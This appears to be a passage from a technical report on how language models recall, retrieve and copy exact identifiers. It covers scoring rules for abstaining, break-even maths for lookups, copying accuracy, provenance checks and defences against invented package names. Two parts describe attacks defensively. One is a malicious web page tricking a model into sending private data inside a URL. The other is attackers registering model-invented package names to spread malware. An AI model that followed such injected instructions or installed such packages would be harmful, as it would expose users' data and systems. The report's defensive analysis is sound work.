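| What the model does | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Total score at *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 900 | 100 | 90.0% | 0 |
| Abstains on every identifier | 760 | 40 | 76.0% | +400 |
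| Abstains on 80 identifiers | 878 | 42 | 87.8% | +500 |

The model that answers every question ranks first by accuracy but last by confidence-target score. Its total score is zero because it gains 400 points on the semantic claims and loses 400 on the identifiers, so this score also needs to be reported separately for each kind of question.

Kalai and colleagues found a case on SimpleQA where scoring by accuracy rewarded guessing. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and didn't answer the rest. Accuracy was therefore higher for o4-mini, even though it made almost four times as many errors. When both models were prompted to always guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% against 20.2%.

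They also tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of the time: each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. When the prompt did not state a scoring rule, the safeguard cut GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42% but raised its average score, with a one-point penalty for wrong answers, from 0.05 to 0.28. A developer who cared about accuracy would have rejected it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty. At a penalty of zero, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

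A large penalty can change the size of the difference between models. With nine points off for each wrong answer, Gemini 4 Carbon would average about +0.17 per question on the AA-Omniscience results above, and Claude Fable 5.1 about −1.3. That would be unfair to Claude, which might have abstained more if the prompt had stated such a large penalty.

### Objections to the proposal

Models may not follow the target. In Moon's test, raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models abstain more, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the line that offered "I abstain" and by 5.5 points without it. The models hardly responded to the target even when the prompt gave them the probability that their answer was right. They had only 3 to 8 billion parameters. The four larger models tested by Kalai and colleagues did abstain more as the target rose, but without the safeguard they still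 scored below zero at targets of 0.75 and 0.9, so they would have done better by never answering.

This is a good reason not to rely on the instruction in a working system, but the score is just as useful as a test. It is meant to reveal such failures, which a high abstention rate could hide.

A program outside the model can also apply the target. Moon asked the models whether their answers were right, used graded answers to convert the replies into probabilities, and kept only the answers above the target. At a target of 0.5, this did better than the "I abstain" line when the graded answers came from the same set of questions. But when the graded answers came from TriviaQA and the test questions from PopQA, another trivia set, the result at a target of 0.75 was worse than abstaining every time.

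Another objection is that real users rarely state a target, though this matters less for agents, since a developer can put the target in the agent's standing instructions. Kalai and colleagues accept that tests without a stated target are closer to normal use. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) applies a four-point penalty (a target of 0.8) without telling the systems it tests, to measure how commercial products behave as sold. The drawback is that the choice of hidden penalty can decide whether a cautious model or a bold one ranks higher.

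The score might also reward models for abstaining. A model that always abstained would have come fourth of 36 when AA-Omniscience launched. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), another test of factual knowledge, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions. But abstaining can be valuable. In the same test, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each answered 38.8% of questions acceptably, but Llama gave wrong answers to 30.0% and Gemma to 58.7%. Scoring an abstention as zero is reasonable if a model's answers would do more harm than good. Publishing accuracy beside the score shows when a model has avoided errors by answering very few questions.

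A single penalty doesn't reflect that some errors do more damage than others. An invented checksum that makes verification fail usually does less damage than the hash of the wrong commit. A tester can set a higher target for strings whose errors are likely to go unnoticed. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" are crude categories, but they suit identifiers better than most answers because a partly right identifier is still wrong.

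For identifiers, marking errors are perhaps the most serious practical problem. At a target of 0.9, marking a right answer as wrong lowers the model's total by ten points, because the model loses nine points instead of gaining one. A model that answers every question and is right 95% of the time scores 0.50 on average. If the checker wrongly rejects 2% of the right answers, that average falls to 0.31. Registry checks can easily make that many mistakes, as the import names in Churilov's package test showed. A tester who uses a high target should therefore check every rejected answer by hand, or a large sample if there are too many.

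## Deciding when an agent must look an identifier up

An agent that doubts an identifier can look it up, whereas a model without tools can only guess or abstain. Whether it should do so depends on how much time and compute a lookup takes, how much harm a mistake would do, and how often memory and the lookup each give the right string.

### The break-even point

Let *p* be the chance that a recalled identifier is right, *q* the chance that the agent has the right one after a lookup, *L* the cost of using a wrong one and *c* the cost of the lookup. Recall has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*L*. A lookup has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*L* + *c*, because lookups go wrong too. The lookup is cheaper when

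$$(q-p)L>c$$

and recall is cheaper when *p* is above *q* − *c*/*L*.

Suppose a wrong identifier wastes $20 of a developer's time, a lookup costs one cent and lookups are right 99% of the time. Recall is then cheaper only if *p* is above 0.9895. One cent is a realistic price. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 searched the web on 32% of 500 questions in one test, at a total search cost of $0.94, or about 0.6 cents per question searched. Public package registries charge nothing for a request, although the model still has to read the reply.

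The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Recall is cheaper if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| *L* = $20, *c* = $0.01, *q* = 99% | 98.95% |
| An error costs $2,000 | 99.0% |
| Someone whose time costs $60 an hour waits ten seconds for the lookup | 98.1% |
| Lookups are right only 88.6% of the time | 88.55% |
| Every error shows up at once and costs five cents to fix | 79% |
| The query reveals something worth $5 to keep private | 74% |

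The 88.6% figure is OntologyAligner's accuracy on Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) codes with Claude Opus 5. It varied greatly with the wording of the phrase, so an estimate of *q* has to come from requests like those the agent will make.

A misjudgement near the threshold costs little. In the $20 example, recalling a string that has a 98.5% chance of being right costs nine cents more on average than looking it up. At 90%, the difference is $1.79.

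### Proving that recall is good enough

A developer who wants to let an agent recall identifiers needs evidence that its most confident answers are right about 99% of the time. To estimate an accuracy of 99% to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence, the number of checked answers must be about

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\times0.99\times0.01}{0.005^2}\approx1{,}500$$

To measure an accuracy of 99% to within half a point, the developer needs about 1,500 answers from the top confidence band. If a tenth of the model's answers fall in that band, this takes about 15,000 answers in total. That margin is still too wide to tell whether the accuracy is above 98.95%. Narrowing it to 0.05 points would take about 150,000 answers in the band.

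The sample can be smaller if every answer in it is right. If the model gets all 284 sampled answers in the band right, the developer can be 95% confident that its accuracy there is above 98.95%. But a model with a true accuracy of 99% in the band would get all 284 right only about 6% of the time, and one with 99.9% about 75% of the time.

The developer would have to repeat the test for each kind of identifier, for common and rare ones separately, and for each new model. Checking the answers also requires a registry, and an agent with access to the same registry could look the identifier up.

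Published calibration methods aren't this precise. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) asked the small model Qwen3-8B how confident it was about questions from the trivia set PopQA, many of which concern obscure subjects. Rescaling its stated confidence using checked answers cut the expected calibration error from 0.618 to 0.029, but an average gap of about three percentage points is still too large here. If an identifier marked 99% were right only 96% of the time, recalling it would cost 59 cents more than a one-cent lookup.

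### Three policies in one example

An agent could always look an identifier up, look it up only when its confidence is low, or recall it and then verify it. Suppose the agent needs 1,000 identifiers. The model has high confidence in 600 and gets 98% of those right. It has low confidence in the other 400 and gets half of those right. Each error costs $20, and each lookup or check costs one cent.

| Policy | Wrong identifiers used | Lookups and checks | Total cost |
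|---|---|---|---|
| Recall everything | 212 | 0 | $4,240 |
| Always retrieve | 10 | 1,000 | $210 |
| Retrieve when confidence is low | 16 | 400 | $324 |
| Recall, then check that the string exists | 107 | 1,106 | $2,152 |
| Recall, then compare the registry's entry with the request | 4 | 1,210 | $96 |

The calculation assumes that half of the wrong strings exist, that comparing entries catches 99% of wrong strings, and that neither check rejects a correct string. When a string fails either check, the agent looks up the identifier.

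Compared with always retrieving, retrieving only when confidence is low saves $6 in lookups but adds $120 in error costs. Verification can be the best policy or nearly the worst, depending on what the agent checks. Checking only that an identifier exists misses every real identifier assigned to the wrong item, including most of GPT-4's wrong Gene Ontology codes. Comparing the identifier's entry with the intended item works best because the agent accepts a wrong identifier only if two steps fail.

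### Evidence for always retrieving

In PinTrace, the benchmark of library versions, Wang and colleagues repeated their test with an instruction to avoid versions with known vulnerabilities, and again with suitable versions written into the prompt. For the 91% of libraries that had a release without known vulnerabilities, they chose the newest such release. For the rest, they usually chose the release with the fewest known vulnerabilities. They also tested a variant that added documentation for the functions in each library.

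The first column of figures below gives the range across ten models. The last column shows how often Claude Sonnet 4.6's code passed the installation and compatibility checks on a second set of programming tasks.

| Prompt | Tasks with a vulnerable version | The same, Sonnet 4.6 | Compatible code, Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 36.7–55.7% | 50.5% | 16.2% |
| Instruction to avoid vulnerable versions | 36.8–54.9% | 54.8% | 38.0% |
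| Suitable versions supplied | 10.9–27.6% | 15.0% | 90.5% |
| Suitable versions and documentation supplied | 11.6–26.6% | 16.0% | 89.4% |

The instruction cut the share of tasks with a vulnerable version by at most 2.2 percentage points for any model, and increased it for four. It also made several models' code more compatible, though that was not its purpose. Supplying versions improved both measures for every model. Much of the remaining risk came from libraries that the models added, for which the prompt gave no version.

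This experiment shows the value of having the right string in the prompt. It doesn't test whether an agent would find that string on its own, because the researchers did the lookups in advance.

Djire and colleagues tested a less reliable form of retrieval. They compared seven defences against invented package names, using the same eight small models and four programming languages (32 settings). Five defences changed how the model chose its tokens, and another had the model criticise and revise its own list. The retrieval defence, which put five packages from the registry into the prompt, reduced the average share of invented names from 29.7% to 18.1%. The next best methods, self-revision and always taking the most probable token, both reduced it to 25.6%.

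According to the paper's abstract, retrieval reduced invented names in 18 of the 32 settings, but the detailed results show a lower rate than ordinary sampling in 24 settings and the lowest rate of any method in 19. In JavaScript, however, retrieval raised the rate for seven of the eight models, and the smallest Gemma model's rate rose from 33.7% to 60.9%. Djire and colleagues suspect the cause was the JavaScript package index or the way they searched it, but they did not confirm this. The models could also write names that were not among the five retrieved.

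Searching can also make a model answer when it shouldn't. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search improved accuracy on answerable questions by 24.0% on average but made models 12.8% worse at abstaining on unanswerable ones. Some papers have no DOI and some symptoms have no ontology code, so a lookup tool should be able to return "no match", and the agent should accept that as an answer.

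### Evidence for retrieving when confidence is low

Always retrieving can do serious harm when the search often returns the wrong page. Jain and colleagues tested this with their tasks on cloud-service functions, using a search tool that they had set to find the right documentation only half the time. For selective retrieval, they used three steps:

1. The model writes a function call from memory.
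2. A program checks whether the function's name is in an index of real ones, and whether every token of the name had a probability of at least 0.8.
3. If the name fails either test, the program retrieves documentation and the model writes the call again.

The table shows how often GPT-4o wrote a valid call.

| Policy | Common functions | Rare functions | All functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 93.7% | 38.6% | 66.4% |
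| Always retrieve | 54.6% | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Retrieve selectively | 94.2% | 55.4% | 74.6% |

Selective retrieval looked up 3% of the common functions and 51% of the rare ones. For common functions, *q* was much lower than *p*, so a lookup would have been a mistake even if it took no time or compute.

The search tool's low accuracy caused much of this damage. In tests with a smaller model, StarCoder2-3B, retrieval had to find the right page more than 80% of the time to avoid making calls to common functions worse. When it always found the right page, the share of valid calls across all functions rose from 42% to 87%. Searching a registry for an exact name should be much closer to perfect retrieval.

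Ding and colleagues reduced the reward for a right answer by 35% to 90% for each retrieval, instead of making retrieval inaccurate. On PopQA, Qwen3-8B was right 22.6% of the time from memory and 57.8% when it always retrieved, but because of the penalty, always retrieving earned slightly less reward than never retrieving. An agent that received its rescaled confidence in the prompt earned the most reward. It retrieved for 65.3% of questions and got 51.2% right.

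In the $20 example, a lookup costs only 0.05% as much as an error, so accuracy matters far more than the number of retrievals. Always retrieving was more accurate. The agent would presumably have retrieved more often if retrieval had cost less.

Wu and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model needed to search, and used them on requests to describe people, places and other things. Another model scored the factual accuracy of each description from 0 to 1. For two of the six open models, searching only when the probe predicted a need, on about 70% of the requests, gave the same average score as searching every time. The other four scored 0.01 to 0.04 lower when they searched selectively. At one cent per search, the probes saved at most about a third of a cent per request.

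### Evidence for recalling and then verifying

Jain and colleagues also tested the index check without the confidence threshold, on StarCoder2-3B. The program retrieved documentation only if the function the model had named did not exist. This raised valid calls for rare functions from 11.6% to 36.0%, while accuracy on common functions stayed about the same. Always retrieving documentation raised the figure for rare functions to 46.1%. Part of the shortfall came from cases where the model had named a real function that was wrong for the task.

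Checking links after writing them has worked well for catching dead ones. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing their own URLs, and fewer than 1% of the links in the final answers were confirmed as dead. This check doesn't show whether each page supports the claim it is cited for.

### Leaving the choice to the model

Many products let the model decide when to search, and models differ widely in how often they do. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, sent the same 1,000 user prompts to four models. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 14% of them, DeepSeek V4 Flash on 58%, Grok 4.3 on 77% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 83%.

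The system's instructions explain only part of such differences. OpenAI's o4-mini searched on 634 of the prompts with its own instructions and on 478 with those for GPT-5.3-chat, which is still more than three times as many as GPT-5.3-chat searched on. A developer who writes "look up identifiers" in a prompt will therefore get different behaviour from different models.

All four models gave better answers to the prompts they chose not to search on, so they had some sense of which questions were easy. On the prompts they did choose to search on, searching usually made the answers more accurate, but it made Claude's slightly less accurate. A model graded the answers on a five-point scale, and its ratings were within one point of a person's 67% to 77% of the time.

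The wording of a question also affects whether a model searches. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about widely known facts and 200 about news from after the models' training. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions and on 1% of the familiar ones. They were scored on a scale from −1 to 1 that mainly rewards searching and then answering correctly. Their scores on news questions fell from about 0.84 to below 0.6 when the question had no cue such as a year or the word "recent".

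Mistral Small searched on only 20% of the news questions, although it was right 38 of the 39 times it did. The comparison with GPT-5 mini isn't quite fair, because Mistral Small's prompt included a sentence discouraging unnecessary searches, which a bug in the test code left out of GPT-5 mini's prompt.

These results are worrying for identifiers because a question about one may contain no cue to search. The word "latest" is a cue in "What is the latest version of NumPy?", but "What is the HPO code for ataxia?" has none. A question about an old, obscure code also falls outside both groups of questions, since the code is neither news nor common knowledge.

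Wu and colleagues compared fixed search policies with letting the model decide whether to search, using the same 500 requests for descriptions. For all seven models, always searching scored at least as well as letting the model decide. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without search, 0.86 when it always searched and 0.85 when it decided for itself. Picking the better of its answers with and without search for each request would have scored 0.94. This overstates how much better decisions could help, because picking the higher of two noisy scores raises the average even if search makes no difference.

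### The argument for mandatory retrieval

The case for making an agent look up every exact identifier has four premises:

1. A lookup costs much less than an error.
2. The model's confidence isn't reliable enough to show which lookups are unnecessary.
3. Many wrong identifiers cause no visible failure.
4. A lookup gives the right string at least as often as memory does.

People who make this argument may leave the fourth premise unstated, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

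Registry lookups take little time, even in bulk. Churilov made 14,821 requests to package registries in about two and a half hours, with no server errors or rate-limit refusals. Waiting a few seconds for a lookup barely changes the break-even point, as the ten-second example showed.

An agent can avoid most of the lookup delay, and the need for a connection, by keeping a local copy of the registry. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that stores a list of package names and, when the model writes an installation command, blocks any token that couldn't lead to a listed name. The program cut invented names to zero in tests on five models and added 0.05 to 0.3 seconds per response. It requires control over the model's token choices, which most commercial interfaces don't offer. It also guarantees only that a name is on the list, so the model can still choose the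 wrong package.

Privacy is a better reason not to send a query. A search for a patient's unusual combination of symptoms could help identify the patient, and a request for a company's internal package could reveal an unreleased product. If the privacy cost is $5, then under the rule the agent should rely on recall when its confidence is above 74%. But a local copy again lets the agent check the identifier as accurately as a lookup would, without sending anything out.

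An agent with neither a connection nor a suitable copy must either recall the identifier or leave it blank. If a right string is worth *V* and a wrong one costs *L*, recall is the better choice only when *p*, the probability that the string is right, is above *L*/(*L* + *V*). With *V* at $1 and *L* at $20, that threshold is about 95%. Below it, the agent should leave a marked gap for someone to fill in later.

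Looking up the package name `numpy` seems pointless, and models probably recall some famous strings with more than 99% accuracy, but it is hard to decide which strings are famous enough. Even on Pathirage and Srijomkwan's widely known facts, the five models were right 98.5% to 99.5% of the time without search, a range that spans the 98.95% threshold. Those were multiple-choice questions, and writing out an exact string is harder.

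A developer can instead check a few hundred common identifiers once and store them. The agent can then copy a name such as `numpy` from the list with almost no extra work. This is still a lookup, so it answers the objection without relying on the model's confidence.

**Silent errors.** Some wrong strings cause visible failures, as when an installer can't find a version. If every error were visible and cost five cents to fix, recall would be reasonable above 79%. But even a small share of silent errors can justify mandatory retrieval. If nine errors in ten cost five cents and the tenth is silent and costs $20, the average error costs about $2.05, and the threshold goes back up to 98.5%.

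The argument for looking an identifier up is weakest when sources may be stale or hostile. Djire and colleagues' JavaScript results and Jain and colleagues' unreliable search tool both show that retrieval can be worse than memory. An index can also be out of date, as DeepSeek's was in some of the Java version lookups. A stale index is a reason to use the registry itself instead of a general web search, but seldom a reason to prefer memory, since what a model remembers about versions is usually even older.

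Attackers can put false entries in an open registry. Within about six months, people had registered about 1% of the invented package names in Churilov's study, and at least one of those packages contained malware. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had hosted malware before the registries removed it. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) points out that checking whether a name exists is the easiest defence but doesn't stop such attacks.

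Relying on memory doesn't help either, because the agent would install the same package. It should instead start the lookup from the task rather than the remembered name, for example by reading the installation page of the project the user wants. An agent should look up the names of a company's internal packages only in that company's own registry. Churilov cites a 2021 disclosure by a researcher named Birsan, which showed that an installer can silently replace an internal package with a public one of the same name.

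The argument holds for identifiers that the agent can look up precisely in an authoritative source. The agent may still recall a string first if it then compares the registry's full entry with the request. Selective retrieval is better when the only available search is unreliable.

### A policy for each kind of identifier

The policies below assume that a wrong string has serious consequences and that the agent can access the named source. The policies for ontology codes, package names, versions and function names have some direct experimental support. Those for DOIs and hashes are based mainly on those consequences and on how rarely models can recall such strings.

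| Identifier | Policy | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ontology code | Always retrieve, from a local copy if the query is private | Wrong codes often belong to other entries |
| DOI | Always retrieve, using the title and authors | An existence check would pass another paper's DOI |
| URL | Always retrieve, and use the address of a page the agent has opened | Models invent plausible addresses, and real pages move |
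| Public package name | Recall, then compare the registry's entry with the task | Recall is usually right, but attackers can register invented names |
| Internal package name | Always retrieve, from the company's registry only | A public lookup can leak the name or find an impostor |
| Latest or safe version | Always retrieve | The answer changes after training |
| Commit hash | Always retrieve, from the intended repository | The hash of the wrong commit can run the wrong code |
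| File checksum | Calculate it, or copy it from the publisher | Memory can't supply the hash of a new file |
| Function in a software library | Always retrieve if the search is precise, otherwise only when the name is missing from an index or confidence is low | Irrelevant documentation makes common functions worse |
| Gene symbol | Recall, then compare the database entry with the protein | Recall is good for common genes, but 95% is still below the threshold |

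## Checking the string before it is used

An agent can look up the right identifier and still use a wrong one. To copy a string from a search result into a command, a language model normally writes it out again, token by token. It may drop a character, join parts of two similar strings or use an old string from memory instead. Ordinary software can catch most of these errors, because it is easy to check whether two strings match exactly.

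### How well models copy

The arithmetic for recalled hashes applies to copied ones too. At 99% accuracy per character, with independent errors, a model would copy only about 67% of 40-character commit hashes correctly. To copy 999 in every 1,000 correctly, it would need about 99.9975% accuracy per character.

Current models copy random text far more accurately than the 99% in this example. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Under Repetition*, gave leading models strings of up to 3,000 letters, with 50 trials for each length and type of string. The models copied random letters almost perfectly, whereas at 99% accuracy per letter they would almost never have copied a 3,000-letter string correctly. If a model copied all 50 of the longest strings correctly, we could be 95% confident that it miscopies fewer than about 1 in 1,250 commit hashes. Even at that rate, about a third of files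 containing 500 hashes would have at least one error.

The models did much worse on long runs of the same letter, often writing far too many letters or stopping early. Transformers seem to copy by finding the place in the source that matches the last few characters they wrote, then writing whatever comes next. This is harder in a run of identical letters, where every place looks the same, than in a random string, where only one place matches.

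A hash almost never contains a long run, but web addresses from one site share long stretches, as do neighbouring ontology codes. If the last few characters a model has written match several entries in a list, it could continue with the wrong one and produce a blend of entries. Guo and colleagues didn't test such lists, so this is only a plausible extension of their result.

Weaker models can be much less accurate. Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, asked 11 open models to copy lists of 28-digit decimal numbers into Python code. With 100 numbers, gpt-oss-120b copied the whole list correctly in every run. Llama 3.3 70B lost about one number in 300, which spoiled a third of its lists. Six models, including one with 123 billion parameters, lost more than half of the numbers.

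No model copied a list of 300 numbers completely in any of 2,200 runs. Many of these failures were probably not copying errors, because 45% of the outputs contained none of the numbers, and Haque and colleagues suspect that a limit on output length cut off some of the others. The shorter lists are therefore better evidence of how well models copy single identifiers. But even for those lists, the test only checked that each number appeared somewhere in the code, so a number assigned to the wrong variable counted as correct.

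### Invented values in tool calls

An agent may also fill in a tool call with a value it never looked up. Chethan (2026), in *The Semantic Training Gap*, tested Qwen3-32B with tools for querying factory data. When the tools accepted any text as an identifier, the model invented 43% of the identifiers across 72 calls.

Chethan, who works at Siemens, saw how such an error can go unnoticed while he was developing the system. Asked about faults at a bonding station, the model searched for "BOND-1", but the station's identifier was S4. The search found no records, and the model reported that the station had no faults, although it had the highest fault rate on the production line that week.

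*StateMirror* (2026) examined 9,595 confirmed cases in which a coding agent's tool call relied on something that wasn't there. More than 85% involved files or Python names. When the agent recovered, it typically took three steps and 22,400 tokens. In 30.3% of cases, the agent never retried the call.

Agent software can check a tool call against a *schema*, which declares the tool's parameters and the type of value each accepts. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) divides tool-call errors into five classes, including calls to nonexistent tools, undeclared parameters and values of the wrong type. None of the classes covers a made-up value of the right type, such as "BOND-1" or an invented commit hash. Both are valid text, so they would pass unless the schema lists the permitted values.

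Other safeguards can catch such strings, but most of them miss a real string that belongs to something else:

| Safeguard | Miscopied string | Invented string | Real string for the wrong item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only strings that the user or a tool supplied | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Have the model write a short label that software expands | Prevented | Prevented | Missed |
| Allow only strings on a list | Prevented | Prevented | Missed |
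| Check that the string exists | Usually caught | Caught, unless someone has registered it | Missed |
| Compare the registry's entry with the request | Usually caught | Usually caught | Usually caught |

### Provenance checks

A *provenance check* tests whether the string an agent uses was copied from a tool result or the user, rather than produced from memory. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use business software, applies much the same standard when it classifies errors. It counts an ID or URL as invented if the agent presents it as true without a basis in the user's input or the record of the task. A provenance check applies this test before the agent acts:

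1. The software records every identifier in the user's messages and the tool results, but not those in the model's own text.
2. Before each action, it extracts the identifiers from the agent's command.
3. It looks for an exact match in the record, ignoring only differences that the registry ignores.
4. If there is no match, it blocks the action and tells the agent to look the identifier up.

A miscopied hash fails this check, as does one made from parts of two others. A correct identifier recalled from memory also fails, but the only result is an unnecessary lookup.

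Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the developer documentation for a tool that lets Claude read web pages, describes a check that blocks URLs Claude made up. Claude can fetch a URL only if it came from the user, one of the developer's own tools, or an earlier search or fetch. The documentation gives security as the reason, since a malicious page could otherwise trick Claude into sending private data inside a web address. The rule should also improve accuracy, but only for pages that Claude fetches. It doesn't stop Claude from writing an invented URL in its answer.

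The record must also exclude strings that only seem to come from a tool. An agent could write an invented URL into a program, run the program and receive the URL back as output. Anthropic's tool therefore rejects URLs from its code-execution tools. A later version of Anthropic's documentation describes a setting that also excludes URLs found only in results from the developer's own tools. The setting would help if one of those tools could read a file the agent had written.

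Provenance alone doesn't show that an identifier is correct. If a search returns ten DOIs, all ten pass the check, including the nine that belong to other papers. The check can also block legitimate strings that an agent has to build, such as the URL for page 2 of the results. A developer can allow these with a fixed pattern in which only the page number varies.

### Short handles

An agent's software can give each retrieved identifier a short label, or *handle*, such as R17. The model writes the handle, and the software replaces it with the full string. Because the model doesn't copy the string itself, it can't change a digit of a hash or combine two URLs.

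The model can still write the wrong handle, and if that handle is in use, it will point to a real identifier for the wrong item. If 20 of the 100 possible two-digit handles are in use, a random slip will land on another one in use about 19% of the time. With 20 random four-character handles made of letters and digits, this would almost never happen. For important actions, the model can give the item's name beside the handle so that the software can check that they match.

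Handles only help with identifiers that the software has already retrieved. Each handle must also refer to the same identifier throughout a task. If a second search reuses R17 for a different page, a handle that was correct earlier in the conversation will lead to the wrong page.

### Output restricted to a list

Software can also prevent a model from writing any identifier that isn't on a list of known ones. PackMonitor does this for package names, and *Octen-WebGR* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does it for 201 million web addresses.

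One system gives each web address a unique pair of numbers, each between 0 and 65,535, and uses a model with 4 billion parameters trained to produce the pair for a given search. The software allows only a first number that begins an existing pair, then only a second number that completes one. A table converts the pair into the full address, so the model writes just two tokens and can't misspell or invent a URL.

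Xu and colleagues tested the system on searches by people trying to reach a particular page. It ranked the right page first for 59.6% of this traffic, compared with at most 37.5% for leading language models answering from memory. For the other 40%, its first result was an address from the table that belonged to another page.

About half of those failures were unavoidable, because the right page was in the table for only 79.2% of the traffic. When it was, the system ranked it first about three-quarters of the time. Whether the model remembered which page went with a search depended mainly on how often, and how late in training, it had seen the two together, so rarely visited pages remained difficult.

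Forcing a model to choose from a restricted list can make its errors harder to notice. A model that has no code for an unusual symptom might invent one if it could answer freely, and a registry check could catch the invented code. If it has to pick a listed code, it will give a real code for something else. The list should therefore include an option such as "none of these".

In Chethan's best result, the share of invented identifiers fell from 43% to zero when the tools accepted only identifiers from the factory's own list. The same caution applies here, because such a restriction should produce this drop, and the drop doesn't show how often the model chose the correct station. Most of the test factories had only six stations, so the full list fitted easily into the tool's description. A registry with millions of entries would need a search step first.

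### Letting models check their own links

A registry check comes after the model has written the string. Rao and colleagues tested such a check for web links on 435 questions from ExpertQA. They gave three models a small program that sorts links into live, dead (with an archived copy) and likely fabricated (with no archived copy), much as their main test did. The program labels blocked requests, failed connections and other unclear results as unknown.

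The models could test their links and replace bad ones before giving a final answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 did this while searching, with Claude averaging four rounds and GPT-5.1 two and a half. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote an answer and then checked it in a separate step, because its interface didn't allow the search and link-checking tools at the same time.

The paper gives two sets of results that don't agree. Its text reports the share of broken links before and after the models had the tool. Its detailed results list dead and likely fabricated links separately, and the fourth column below adds them together.

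| Model | Broken before | Broken after, according to the text | Broken after, from the detailed results | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 20.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 10.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 2.4% | 19.7% |

The conflict matters most for GPT-5.1, whose rate of broken links fell below 1% only on the count in the text. The rates for Claude and Gemini fell below 1% on either count. The detailed results class 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links as likely fabricated and another 0.6% as dead. Rao and colleagues define fabricated links as a subset of broken ones, so 1.8% can't be fabricated if only 0.6% are broken. The detailed percentages may cover every link a model proposed, including some it later replaced, while the text covers only final answers. That could explain the figures for GPT-5.1 and Gemini, but it fits Claude less well,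 because Claude's figure is higher in the text than in the detailed results.

The size of the improvement is uncertain too. GPT-5.1 supplied 46.4 links per question in the main ExpertQA test, but 11.1 in this experiment. Many of the links in the main test may have come from the search tool's list of results. If the "before" figures come from those longer lists, part of the fall could be due to a change in which links the researchers counted.

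Some of the unknown links are probably dead too. Rao and colleagues opened 600 such links from the main test in a full browser and found that 11% were dead. Applying each model's rate from that sample to this experiment would add 1.4 to 2.2 dead links per 100. For Claude and Gemini, that is more than the number of dead links the tool confirmed.

In a preliminary test, the small model GPT-5-nano called the checking tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged. In its final answers, 7.5% of the links weren't live, and 48 fabricated links remained, some after as many as 14 rounds. A developer can avoid this by having software remove any link that fails the check, whatever the model does with the warning.

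Asking the model to guess again is also a poor response to a failed check. *Names Can Hurt* tested a system that made a small Llama model rewrite its code when a detector flagged a package. One retry fixed 28 of 114 flagged answers. The system then passed 85 of the remaining cases to a larger Llama model, which fixed only 14. The larger model had probably learned many of the same wrong names. After a failed check, the agent should go back to the task and search for a package that does what it needs.

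### When an invented name exists

An existence check no longer catches an invented name once somebody registers it. In Churilov's study, 25 of the 2,282 invented names (about 1%) had been registered within roughly six months. One of the 25 had contained malware, which npm removed. Another was a name reservation, and a third was an empty package. Churilov didn't inspect the other 22, which may include honest projects and names that researchers had registered to protect users.

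The list of 104 names that all five models invented had been online by accident for most of that time, which allowed a test of whether publishing such names attracts registrations. In the main comparison, none of 87 published names had been registered, compared with 2 of 101 similar unpublished names. But the test could reliably detect only a large effect, such as an increase in the registration rate from 1% to about 10.5%, so it doesn't show that publishing a list is safe.

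At least 23 of the suggested names had carried malware before the test, and npm had replaced the malicious packages under 13 of them with harmless placeholders. An existence check would pass those 13 names despite their known history of malware. A better check would look the name up in a database of malicious packages and reject placeholders.

The detector in *Names Can Hurt* combines an existence check with a classifier that looks for suspicious details. Over 385 runs, it flagged names 179 times, and in half of those cases the package was on PyPI. The study presents these packages as lookalikes of well-known projects that an existence check would miss.

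That figure probably overstates the problem. At least 54 of the 90 flags on existing packages were for correct import names of popular packages, so the code may have been right in many of these cases. However, a person or an agent who installs a package by its import name can get somebody else's package. A checker should therefore convert import names to registry names before looking them up.

The classifier relied mostly on the number of people maintaining a package and whether its entry linked to GitHub. A hand-written rule with two features worked just as well. These details can serve as a warning, but they can't establish whether a package is genuine, since a genuine new project may have one maintainer and no link, and an attacker could easily add a link.

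The detector in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) attaches a probability to each warning instead of a yes or no. It first checks whether an imported package exists. If the package does exist, the detector looks at details such as its age, its number of releases and whether it names an author. A developer can then block imports with a high probability of being invented and have a person review the doubtful ones.

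Researchers tested a check that uses details about a package beyond whether it exists. They ran it on 1,734 pieces of Python code from six models. The models invented almost no imports on ordinary tasks. On prompts about obscure or nonexistent libraries, the extra details produced ten warnings that an existence check would have missed, each with a probability of about 30%. All ten concerned two packages, and the researchers don't claim that either was malicious.

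Hillah and colleagues report an expected calibration error of 0.029, but two packages are far too few to test whether a 30% warning is right 30% of the time. Their significance test treats the ten warnings as independent and gives a *p*-value of 0.002, but counting each of the two packages once would give 0.5.

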